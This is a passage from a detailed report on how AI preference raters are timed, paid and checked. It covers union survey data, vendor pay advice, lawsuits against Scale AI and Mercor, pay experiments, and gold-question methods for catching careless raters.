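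| 2025 | Label a pair for Skywork-Reward-V2 | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Reported by researchers |

The 2025 dates for workers' accounts show when the account was published or the worker was interviewed, so the work itself may be older. The table has no figure from 2026, and the Claude Opus 5 system card doesn't include one.

### Google's reply

Google defended its no-skipping rule to Engadget by saying that ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms. That defense would also apply to short timers, because if no model trains on the scores, no model can learn from a rater's hurried mistakes.

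Google uses the scores "in aggregate", which evens out random mistakes but not a bias that raters share. Suppose two versions of Gemini are equally good. If hurried raters guess, each version wins about half of 10,000 comparisons, and Google correctly concludes that they are level. But if one version writes longer answers, and raters without time to check facts choose the longer answer 55 percent of the time, that version wins by ten percentage points, and another 10,000 comparisons won't close the gap.

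If engineers release the version with the better score, the ratings have affected the product without a reward model. How often that happens at Google is unknown, since the company also has other measures. It pointed Engadget to one of them, FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that checks an answer's accuracy against the material supplied with the question. Such a test would catch answer B's error on the deposit question only if someone had supplied the Ohio code.

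The statement is also limited to ratings, and raters do other work. Ricardo Levario, one of GlobalLogic's first "super raters", told Fraizer that he often rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Google's statement could therefore be accurate about ratings even if other work by the same people, possibly done under similar timers, went into training.

### What the union survey found

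The accounts from Digitive, Telus and Outlier come from the broadest public study of American data workers' time limits. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released it on September 30 with the Communications Workers of America, its parent union, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks.

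Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They included search raters, writers, AI trainers and people who evaluate chatbots, so the results describe data work in general, not just preference comparisons.

Sixty-nine percent said their job required them to meet AETs. Of these, more than half felt the AET was often too short for them to complete the task accurately. More than 60 percent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it up to someone else because of the AET, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

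The figures on skipping are perhaps the most useful for anyone running a collection. If a third of raters regularly skip tasks they can't finish in the time allowed, the slowest tasks never enter the vendor's average, and the timer looks more realistic than it is. Raters on Gemini may have been less able to skip tasks, because Google's no-skipping rule was in force by the time of the survey.

The percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole workforce, because people chose whether to take part and a survey that spreads through a union's contacts will probably reach more dissatisfied workers than satisfied ones. The union also has an interest in the result because it wants to organize these workers. Respondents may still be right about their own timers, but the share of all American raters who find their AET too short could be well below half.

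The sample is also small. If all 160 people answered the question, about 110 had an AET. Even a random sample of 110 would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Some of the published numbers also conflict. The share of independent contractors is 23 percent in one passage and 19 percent in another.

The survey's main limitation is that it asked people whether they had enough time to be accurate, but nobody checked their work against correct answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that lack of control over the work leads to "higher-risk AI systems", but their data can't establish that. The survey is much better evidence that timers are common at several vendors, and that some raters respond by rushing or avoiding long tasks.

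### How many claims fit into the time

Before hiring raters, a developer can estimate how much fact-checking a timer allows. The estimate below assumes a prompt of 100 words, two answers of 500 words each, and a rater who reads 240 words a minute. It also assumes that the answers contain 20 factual claims in total, that each claim takes two minutes to check, and that entering the rating takes one minute. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements.

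Reading all 1,100 words at 240 words per minute takes about 4.6 minutes, and entering the rating takes another minute, so a rater who checks no claims needs about 5.6 minutes. Checking all 20 claims would add 40 minutes, for a total of about 45.6 minutes.

| Timer | Time left for checking | Claims the rater can check | Chance of checking the one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24.4 minutes | 12 of 20 | 60% |
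| 15 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | None | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The last column also assumes that exactly one claim is false and that the rater picks claims at random. A good rater would often do better by starting with the claims that look doubtful or matter most. But a plausible-looking error, like 45 days with a citation, might be among the last things a rater checks.

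Cutting the time limit from 30 minutes to 15 reduces the number of checks a rater can make by two-thirds, because the reading still takes as long. With a five-minute limit, just reading both answers and entering a rating takes the rater more than half a minute over the limit.

The result depends heavily on how long each check takes. At one minute per claim, the 30-minute timer covers all 20 claims, the 15-minute timer covers 9 and the 10-minute timer covers 4. At four minutes per claim, which might be more realistic for law or medicine, the same timers cover 6, 2 and 1, and the five-minute timer covers none at either speed.

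Partial checking can also bias the comparison. Suppose a rater has time for four checks, uses them all on answer A because it comes first, and finds a mistake. The rater will probably choose B, which may contain three mistakes that the rater had no time to find. Splitting the checks evenly between the answers reduces this problem, as does checking what each answer claims about the same point.

The Ohio deposit question needs far less time. If the prompt and both answers come to 300 words, reading takes 1.25 minutes. The rater can settle the disagreement over 30 or 45 days with one search of the state code. Allowing two minutes for the search and one for the rating brings the total to 4.25 minutes. A five-minute timer would be enough, but three minutes, the shortest deadline reported for Bard, would not.

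A flat timer for a mixed queue is therefore bound to be wrong for many of its tasks. Under the same assumptions, a vendor could instead calculate a time for each comparison:

minutes = words/240 + 1 + 2 × (number of claims to check)

The vendor would need to replace these constants with its own figures from an untimed pilot, and a person or program would have to count the claims. The vendor could then add a margin for slower readers and record every request for an extension. If raters keep asking for more time on tax questions, those questions probably need a longer limit.

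If the client will pay for only ten minutes, the developer can change the task to fit. Attaching the source passage to each claim might reduce the time needed to check it from two minutes to 20 seconds, so the rater could check 13 of the 20 claims. Or the developer can ask raters only about tone and clarity, and pay someone else to check the facts.

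## Choosing how raters are paid

A timer limits how long a rater may spend on a comparison, but the pay scheme determines who bears the cost of each extra minute. The rater bears it under per-task pay, while the vendor or developer bears it under hourly pay, at least until someone sets an hourly output target.

Two data vendors have published advice to clients on how to pay raters. Mercor generally recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, and micro1 also recommends it. Both companies sell raters' time by the hour, so they have an interest in recommending hourly pay, and neither supports its advice with measurements. Their reasoning about incentives is mostly sound, though, and simple arithmetic can test much of it.

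### Pay per task

If a comparison pays $3, a careful rater who takes 12 minutes on each one earns $15 an hour, while a quick rater who takes five minutes earns $36.

Suppose each rater spent two more minutes on every comparison to look up a statute. Each comparison would still pay $3, so the quick rater's earnings would fall from $36 an hour to about $26, and the careful rater's from $15 to about $13. The quick rater would lose more by checking, despite having done less of it to begin with.

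Raters on this scheme also lose money whenever they stop to read instructions or ask questions. Mercor warns that they will speed through instructions and do just enough to avoid discipline, and micro1 adds that they have a reason not to ask for clarification. Reading Surge's 83-page safety guidance takes 2 hours and 46 minutes, which would cost a rater who could be earning $36 an hour about $100.

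A flat price also distorts which tasks get done. Under the time formula for mixed queues, the Ohio deposit question takes 4.25 minutes, so $3 works out to about $42 an hour. The long comparison with 20 factual claims takes 45.6 minutes if the rater checks them all, so the same $3 comes to less than $4 an hour. Raters who can choose will take tasks like the deposit question and skip the long comparisons.

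The vendor could instead pay 30 cents for each estimated minute, or $18 an hour. The deposit question would then pay $1.28 and the long comparison $13.68. Raters would no longer have a reason to avoid the long comparison, but they would still have a reason to rush it. A rater who reads both answers and checks nothing finishes in 5.6 minutes and collects $13.68, a rate of about $147 an hour. Mercor also cautions that complexity is hard to determine and that raters will dispute the results.

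With per-task pay, the developer knows what each label will cost, and a vendor that builds better tools can lower its price. Raters can work at their own pace without software that tracks their time. According to micro1, most vendors and clients choose a flat price per task. Mercor objects that guidelines nearly always change within a month, and each change requires renegotiating the price, which can take weeks.

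The scheme probably works best where mistakes show up quickly, such as when a contractor writes code that can be run. It probably works less well for preference labeling, because a wrong label looks just like a right one.

### Hourly pay and output targets

Hourly pay covers the time raters spend checking facts. At $18 an hour, for example, a rater earns 60 cents for spending two minutes looking up a statute. OpenAI paid WebGPT's raters by the hour. Mercor claims that many of the leading AI labs it works with have adopted hourly pay, which also lets researchers change the task without renegotiating the price.

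A rater paid $18 an hour also earns 60 cents for two minutes of not working. Mercor suggests hiring people whose backgrounds the client can see, keeping them interested in the work, and monitoring how long each person takes. The company micro1 recommends auditing raters' hours against the average for each project.

If managers turn that average into an output target, hourly pay can create the same pressure as per-task pay. Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour and the target is 12 comparisons an hour. The careful rater finishes 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, 56 short of the target of 96. Doing those 56 just as carefully would take another 11.2 hours. If those hours are unpaid, the rater earns $120 for 19.2 hours of work, or $6.25 an hour.

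Most people would cut their time to five minutes instead. They would then work as fast as the quick rater on per-task pay but earn $15 an hour rather than $36, and the vendor would pay $1.25 in wages for each hurried label instead of $3. The penalty for being careful can also be harsher, because a rater who misses a target may lose the job, while a rater on per-task pay who has a slow day loses part of that day's income.

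Accounts from Mercor's own raters resemble this example. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for the Verge investigation that followed Katya. In an excerpt on Longreads, he writes that earning decent money depends partly on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". One interviewee, a television writer he calls Chris, worked for Mercor under a tracking program named Insightful, and the company could deduct any time the program classified as unproductive. Chris saw colleagues mention on Slack that they had exceeded the target time on a tricky task, and the next day they were gone. He began switching the tracker off while he read instructions, and when he passed the target time he kept working for free.

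The target for another worker, a retail expert, fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help, which data vendors forbid. The records would have made her look faster to a client. A worker who still needed eight hours but logged only three and a half would earn 44 percent of her nominal hourly rate.

Mercor acknowledges that "slight pressure" to choose quick tasks may remain under hourly pay, depending on how a client measures performance. The workers Dzieza interviewed describe much stronger pressure, but they are a small share of the roughly 30,000 people Mercor pays.

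### When the client pays per task and the rater works by the hour

Even raters on hourly pay can have a reason to hurry if the developer pays their vendor for each finished task. This arrangement, micro1 warns, gives the vendor a strong incentive to tell raters to work as fast as possible and to stretch the limits of the quality it promised.

Suppose the client pays the vendor $5 for each comparison and the vendor pays raters $20 an hour. A rater who spends 12 minutes on each comparison finishes five an hour, which leaves the vendor $5 after wages to cover everything else. If the rater spends only five minutes on each, the vendor has $40 left. The rater earns $20 either way, so any pressure to hurry has to come through timers, targets and messages from managers. A developer that sees only the price per task and the hourly wage could miss that pressure entirely.

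As a remedy, micro1 proposes that clients ask how raters are paid and pay the vendor a fixed percentage on top of the raters' hourly wage. Mercor uses the same arrangement and calls it "cost-plus". Since Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, a $20 hourly wage would mean a bill of roughly $30 an hour, and the vendor would keep the remaining $10 no matter how fast the rater works.

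But under cost-plus, the vendor earns more when the work takes longer. For 10,000 comparisons at 12 minutes each, raters work 2,000 hours and the vendor keeps $20,000. At 18 minutes, it keeps $30,000. It also earns more if it supplies raters whose wages are higher, and Mercor concedes that vendors may recommend overqualified raters for this reason. Neither company mentions in its advice that slow work raises its own fee. A client can limit this problem by running its own untimed pilot to estimate the hours needed.

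### Caps and bonuses

Vendors can combine an hourly wage with a payment for each task. If h is the hourly wage, p is the payment per task and m is the number of minutes per task, then

hourly earnings = h + 60p/m

A rater paid $12 an hour plus $1 per task earns $17 an hour at 12 minutes per task and $24 at five. Faster work still earns more, but the gap is $7 an hour, compared with $21 under pure per-task pay.

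The table compares five schemes for a rater deciding whether to do two more minutes of checking or submit and start another comparison.

| Scheme | Pay for two more minutes of checking | Pay for another comparison | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per task | Nothing | $3 | Rushing, and skipping hard tasks |
| $18 an hour | 60 cents | Nothing extra | Slow work |
| $18 an hour, for at most 10 minutes per task | 60 cents before the cap, nothing after it | Up to 10 more paid minutes | Avoiding tasks that run over the cap |
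| $12 an hour plus $1 per task | 40 cents | $1 | Some rushing |
| $3 per task plus $1 if a reviewer approves | Nothing, unless it wins approval | $3 or $4 | Neglecting whatever the reviewer doesn't see |

A cap on paid time keeps raters from spending unlimited time on a task. In the table's example, it also cuts hourly pay from $18 to $9 for a rater who needs 20 minutes. Mercor notes that a cap discourages people from taking complex tasks, so fewer raters are willing to do the comparisons that most need checking.

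Outlier, Scale AI's platform, has used a harsher version. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that they could continue past the allotted time at a reduced rate, but that some projects paid nothing for a task left unfinished when the overtime ended. One American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two problems, but the teacher could find only one and would be paid nothing if time ran out.

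Companies offer volume bonuses to get raters to finish more tasks, often because a project is late. A flat bonus adds the same amount for every task. micro1 also describes a tiered bonus that adds $5 per task for the first ten tasks in a period and $15 per task for the next ten, so raters have the most reason to continue when they are most tired. The company warns of people working 18 hours a day to reach the top tier and making more mistakes. Paying a bonus for time instead of tasks may make everyone slower.

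Quality bonuses require someone to measure quality, and Mercor expects disputes over any rating that affects pay. The measure can also fail to capture quality. If a reviewer approves labels based on the written explanation, a rater could earn the bonus by describing how thorough answer B on the Ohio deposit looks, without opening the state code.

Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, used a mixed scheme in Venezuela between March 2020 and April 2021, paying a minimum hourly wage plus bonuses for work such as image tagging and transcription. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analyzed the platform's own data on every participant's hours, quality, bonuses and payments. The program attracted more and more workers through 2020. But the criteria for bonuses and sanctions were unclear, Remotasks capped the hours it would pay for, and participation fell in 2021 as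 conditions worsened. Raters may earn more from a bonus with unclear criteria, but they can't learn from it what to do differently.

### Why paying for output can reduce quality

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which a worker divides effort among several activities and the employer can measure only some of them. Tying pay strongly to the measured activities makes the worker do more of them, partly by taking effort away from the others. In the paper's best-known example, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

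For a rater, the number of comparisons is easy to count and the care behind each one is hard to see. If the worker is indifferent to financial risk, the model gives a simple rule for the best payment per comparison:

best payment = value of one more comparison − (checks lost × value of a check)

"Checks lost" means the number of fact checks a rater gives up to finish one more comparison. Suppose another comparison is worth $5 to the developer, the rater does 1.5 fewer checks to finish it, and each check is worth $2. The best payment is then $5 − $3, or $2 per comparison. If each check is worth $4 instead, the result is −$1, and the developer should pay a flat wage. The best payment per comparison is smaller still when raters dislike unpredictable income and the measure of their output is noisy.

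Under this model, paying by the task is fine when raters have little to check, as with short poems, because the second term is then close to zero. For legal or medical answers, the second term can easily exceed the first.

The argument relies on two assumptions that a developer should examine. The first is that raters on a flat wage will do some checking anyway, because they take pride in the work or are following the guidelines. If they wouldn't, per-task pay can't reduce their checking by much. The second is that working carefully slows raters down. That may not hold for a rater who sees ten questions in a row about Ohio tenancy law, because reading the statute properly for the first question makes the other nine faster.

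### What pay experiments have found

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In their first experiment, 611 people put sets of traffic-camera images in chronological order. Everyone received a base payment plus 0, 1, 5 or 10 cents per set, depending on their group. People who were paid more per set sorted more sets but were no more accurate.

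Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that people judged fair pay by the pay they were offered. Workers who got 1 cent thought they deserved about 5, and those who got 10 thought they deserved about 13. All of them felt somewhat underpaid, so higher pay did not make them feel they owed better work.

Another, simpler explanation is that the extra money rewarded only quantity. But by the multitask argument, accuracy should then have fallen as the payment per set rose, and it didn't. Perhaps the sums were too small, or sorting images leaves little room to trade care for speed. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that a higher price per task always makes people sloppier.

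In a second experiment, workers solving word-search puzzles did better work for less money when paid for each completed puzzle than when paid for each word they found. The size of the paid unit therefore matters. A preference project could, for instance, pay for each completed comparison with its sources recorded, rather than for each click that registers a choice.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for quality, also on Mechanical Turk. Workers received 50 cents for a proofreading task and could earn another $1 by finding enough of the spelling errors the researchers had planted. The bonus improved their work as long as it was large enough for them to notice, but the exact number of errors required made little difference.

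The bonus had no effect on other tasks. Ho and colleagues concluded that a quality bonus helps only when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that a person can do better by trying harder. The Ohio deposit question is effort-responsive if the rater may search the web and has time to do so. Offering another dollar for a query about astrophysics would waste money if the rater knows no astrophysics, because trying harder wouldn't help. A developer could run an untimed pilot to see which kinds of comparison raters get right more often when they spend longer on them.

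Ho and colleagues also found that workers believed bad work might go unpaid even when nobody had promised a bonus, so all pay on the site was partly pay for quality. The same is probably true of contract raters who fear dismissal, if they can tell which mistakes would get them dismissed.

Newer work studies preference data directly, but its findings on pay are theoretical. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the contract between a company and its preference annotators. In the model, a bonus helps only if the company can assess labels well. This is hard to do for preferences, because two careful people can disagree without either being wrong.

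None of these experiments involved people choosing between two long chatbot answers for a living. A vendor could run such an experiment inexpensively. It could randomly assign 100 raters to $3 a task or to an hourly wage with the same expected earnings, give everyone the same comparisons with no timer, and see which group more often picks the answer experts have verified as correct.

### What raters earn in 2026

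Outlier offers up to $7.50 an hour for Tagalog work in the Philippines. It also offers up to $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania and up to $180 for American physicians to evaluate AI answers, according to Infobae's summary of an essay that the Yale researcher Julian Posada published in Rest of World on November 19.

The American physician's rate is 24 times the Philippine rate for Tagalog work, but the physician's job requires a medical degree, so the gap reflects credentials and language as well as country. *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* (Cook) therefore overstates the comparison when it describes the two rates as pay for the same work. To isolate the effect of country, we would need advertisements for the same task with the same qualifications in two countries. These are also maximum rates, and an American without a scarce credential earns far less than the physician.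 The median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey was $15 an hour.

Unpaid time lowers workers' effective hourly pay. John, a British doctoral student, took work at Outlier in December 2024 for $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. He told AlgorithmWatch that over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. If every paid hour earned the full rate, he averaged $11.25 an hour, but the real figure was probably lower because Outlier paid less for overtime.

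Other Outlier workers interviewed for the same investigation estimated their hourly pay after counting all unpaid time. One in Portugal estimated around $4, one in the United States under $5, and one in Germany $7. These are individual recollections, and AlgorithmWatch did not publish timesheets to support them. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions. In October 2026, *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covered a report that again accused Outlier of underpaying people and attracting them with false promises of flexible, well-paid work.

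Waiting for tasks can cost raters as much as training does. After her project's workforce tripled, Victoria, the communications expert who spoke to Bianet, went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the screen, which she could not bill. If a rater earns $40 an hour for three hours and waits another nine, the effective wage is $10 an hour. Raters who face such waits have good reason to take any task that appears, whether or not they know the subject.

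Pay rates also fall while people are doing the work. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands rose, the time allowed shrank and the pay dropped. Katya's third project at Mercor was much like her first, but she had to do a harder task in the same time for $8 an hour less.

The largest documented pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen, which had employed some 5,000 people at its peak, and invited its workers to join another called Nova. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that the two projects were extremely similar, but Musen had paid $21 an hour and Nova started at $16, a cut of 24 percent. Lindsay, a graphic designer who worked on both, told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a Mercor spokesperson called some of the reported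 details inaccurate without specifying which, and stressed that the work is temporary and project-based. The workers tagged videos rather than comparing answers, but Mercor recruits raters in the same way.

Moving between projects adds to raters' unpaid time if each project has its own guidelines to learn. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

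Some raters are never paid for their work. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that he compared pairs of AI answers for about three days and earned roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended his account for breaking its policy and paid him nothing. Outlier's terms let it hold payments during an investigation and withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation, according to Cook. They also let it close an account without notice for any reason.

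Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks. Physicians now work under the terms that Scale AI once wrote for image labelers, but at a much higher rate of pay. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), an excerpt from his book, draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. One was Rogelio, a former computer science teacher who labeled images with his 13-year-old son and earned just over $2 on his first day. When the best-paying task disappeared in early 2021, the family earned less than the $5 a week that the platform Hive required before paying anything.

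### The lawsuits against Scale AI and Mercor

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier contractor, sued Scale AI in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. According to AlgorithmWatch, he alleged that the company had promised him $25 an hour but paid only part of it, did not pay for training or overtime, and wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors.

In 2026, Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and unreimbursed expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Bianet describes the settled claims more broadly, as including unpaid time waiting in queues, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing content.

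Lawyers' fees may take up to about $4.2 million of the sum, which leaves roughly $8.3 million for the workers before other costs. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, but the judge had not ruled by November 17, according to Infobae.

The suit against Mercor, White v. Mercor, is in Texas and has not settled. It alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 experts, including lawyers, doctors and engineers, as contractors. Mercor allegedly set their rates, controlled their hours, monitored their screens through Insightful and deducted hours before paying them. Mercor has asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration, where each worker would have to pursue a claim separately. The court ruled on that request and a motion to dismiss on November 12, but the text of the ruling was still unpublished on November 16. The AI developers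 that buy from Mercor are not parties to the case.

In its published advice, Mercor recommends hiring raters as contractors. It tells clients that contractors must have autonomy over when and how they work, warns that the choice of incentives affects the risk of misclassification, and offers to manage that risk for them. But it also recommends hourly pay and monitoring each person's time, partly to protect quality, and the plaintiffs in Texas cite this kind of monitoring as evidence of control.

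Employees in the United States are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay. If courts decided that raters were employees, vendors would probably have to pay for much of the reading, training and waiting that now goes unpaid. They would also have to pay at least the minimum wage to a rater who took 12 minutes over a comparison.

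## Checking quality and enforcing output targets

Vendors can use pay to reward careful work only if they can recognize it, and a label alone doesn't show how carefully the rater chose it. They therefore judge care indirectly, through tests, planted questions, repeated tasks, reviewers and records of speed, each of which misses some kinds of careless work.

### Entry tests and training

An entry test, such as the paid trial for WebGPT's raters, shows what a person can do under test conditions. Someone who spends 20 minutes finding the Ohio statute in a trial may have only three minutes for a similar question a week later. The vendor also can't be sure that the person who passed the test is the one doing the work.

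Passing a test for one project is weak evidence of skill on the next. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent of data workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024, told Bansal that she had less than a week of training before editing and rating answers on subjects from finance to child development (investigation reprinted by Casilli).

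### Scale AI's hidden questions for OpenAI

A vendor can test raters while they work by mixing gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into the real tasks. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes such a system, built for OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the same project.

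Raters saw a piece of text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best one. OpenAI was retraining its model as the labels came in, so it wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each returned within 30 minutes. If each label took one minute, that would require about 83 people working at once.

Scale AI normally had several people do each task and held finished batches while it learned more about the raters. It didn't have time to do either for OpenAI, so it delivered each label after only one person had made it.

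Scale AI relied on gold questions instead. It first had several trusted raters label the same small set of tasks. When nearly all of them chose the same option, the task became a gold question with that option as its answer. The company opened the project to its wider workforce only once it had enough gold questions. It then used them to estimate each rater's reliability, removed anyone who fell below a threshold, and sent extra gold questions to raters whose work seemed to be slipping.

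This method favors easy questions, because trusted raters are more likely to agree on those. Scale AI acknowledged that its gold questions did not represent the whole set of tasks, but accepted this because it wanted to remove cheats and unqualified people while allowing honest differences in taste.

However, the system had trouble with a shortcut on one project. Raters had to choose the most descriptive of four continuations, which was usually also the longest. Someone who always picked the longest option stayed within Scale AI's tolerance and earned far more than an honest rater. The company noticed when an audit showed a dip in quality and the average time per task fell. It then added gold questions in which the longest option was wrong, and gave them extra weight.

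Ziegler and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. The gold questions came from the original GPT-2, so real tasks began to look different from gold ones as training changed the model's writing. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, OpenAI might also have already trained its reward model on some of that person's labels. The researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future to leave more time for checking.

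Ziegler and colleagues also had no way for raters to raise an alarm. A bug reversed the training signal, so the model learned to produce what raters disliked. The guidelines told raters to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run that has gone wrong.

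### What a failed gold question has to cost

Gold questions discourage rushing only if failing them costs more than rushing earns. Take the careful rater, who finishes five $3 comparisons an hour, and the quick rater, who finishes 12 and so earns $21 more. Suppose 5 percent of their tasks are gold questions, of which careful raters fail 5 percent and quick raters 30 percent. Then

failures per hour = comparisons per hour × share of gold questions × failure rate

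The careful rater averages 5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 failures an hour, and the quick rater averages 12 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.18. The difference is 0.1675, so each failure must cost $21/0.1675, or about $125, to cancel the quick rater's extra $21 an hour. Both would then earn $13.43 an hour.

If both raters fail 5 percent of the gold questions, the penalty has to reach $1,200 to remove the quick rater's advantage, and at that level neither rater earns anything. Because their failure rates are equal, the penalty takes the same average amount from each rater per comparison, so the quick rater earns more until that amount reaches the full $3.

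The table shows the penalty at different failure rates for the quick rater, with the careful rater's rate held at 5 percent. Vendors may find it easier to suspend raters than to fine them, so the table also gives the equivalent suspension in working hours, assuming the rater earns nothing elsewhere while suspended.

| Quick rater's failure rate | Penalty per failure | Equivalent suspension | What both raters then earn per hour |
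|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,200 | None is long enough | $0 with the penalty |
| 10% | $442 | 47 hours | $9.47 |
| 30% | $125 | 9 hours | $13.43 |
| 50% | $73 | 5 hours | $14.09 |

Gold questions therefore need errors that a quick reading misses. The Ohio deposit question would work well, because the wrong answer is longer and has a citation, and anyone who opens the state code can see the error. But a vendor shouldn't use only questions like this, or raters will learn to pick the shorter answer.

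The vendor could also use more gold questions. Raising their share from 5 to 20 percent cuts the penalty from $125 to $31. But the vendor pays $3 for each gold question and gets no new label from it, so the cost of each new label rises from $3.16 to $3.75.

Even with good gold questions, identifying a quick rater takes time. Suppose the vendor removes anyone who fails at least three of their first 20 gold questions. This rule would catch 96 percent of quick raters and wrongly remove about 8 percent of careful ones. But if gold questions make up 5 percent of comparisons, a rater sees 20 of them only after 400 comparisons. By then, a quick rater has worked for 33 hours and submitted 380 other labels that the developer may have to discard.

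### Which questions to plant

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of raters to derive two requirements for gold questions. Their answers should be certain, since otherwise a wrong choice might just reflect a different taste. They should also look like the other tasks, so that raters don't reserve their effort for the gold questions.

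To find such questions cheaply, they run a reward model over the unlabeled comparisons and keep the ones where its prediction is most confident. They tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90 percent of the time on the most confident tenth of comparisons. They suggest having experts screen the selected comparisons.

They tested the questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary comparisons selected by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

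| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Ordinary comparisons separated accurate from inaccurate raters better, as the researchers had predicted. But the two gaps differ by only about four points, and the groups were small. If ten of 45 people failed, for example, their measured accuracy would be based on 70 answers, with a margin of error of about nine points.

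The added instructions could also conflict with the rating task. In one published example, raters had to pick the safer answer, but the added instruction told them to choose one with tips for humiliating an ex-partner. A rater who read both answers but overlooked the instruction would have failed.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the ordinary comparisons may also have made people more careful. The experiment can't show this, because it had no group without gold questions or a bonus. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment did not test whether passing gold questions predicts good work on hard comparisons.

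Choosing questions by a reward model's confidence has a more basic problem. The model may be confident because one answer is obviously better, in which case quick raters will pass too and the penalty rises toward $1,200. Or it may have learned a shortcut from earlier raters, such as a preference for citations, and could then confidently mark B as the correct answer to the deposit question. A vendor should instead look for comparisons whose answers are unclear at a glance but certain once someone has checked the facts. Experts probably have to write many of these by hand.

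### Expert reviewers and repeated tasks

A reviewer who redoes a comparison can catch a shortcut that gold questions miss. But when a rater and a reviewer disagree about a matter of taste, the vendor can't tell whether the rater was careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many reviews it takes to tell whether a rater is careless.

In their model, a rater handles a share η of comparisons carefully and chooses according to personal preference. On the rest, the rater flips a coin. If p is the share of careful raters who prefer answer A and q is the share of experts who do, then

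chance that rater and expert agree = (1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

Suppose 70 percent of each group prefers A, so c = 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of comparisons agrees 56.4 percent of the time. Over 100 reviews, the expected difference is fewer than two agreements, while chance typically shifts the count by about five.

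The researchers applied their model to four preference datasets. On three of them, the company would need roughly 100 to 500 reviews to assess one rater reasonably well, even with an ideal test. The fourth needed far fewer because one answer was clearly better in most of its pairs. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to review a few hundred of them. At 12 minutes each, 300 reviews take 60 hours. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to assess them.

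They propose giving raters some of the same comparisons twice. A careful person should usually make the same choice both times, whatever other people prefer:

chance of the same choice = 0.5 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ accounts for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats the same choice 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of comparisons repeats it 86 percent of the time. That nine-point difference is fairly easy to detect over 100 repeats. At $3 a task, the repeats cost $300, and they don't require an expert.

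Repeated tasks are good at detecting guesses and fatigue, but they can't detect a shortcut that a rater applies consistently. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time and score 100 percent, higher than the careful rater. A rater who trusts answer B's citation will choose B both times. Raters may also remember what they chose before.

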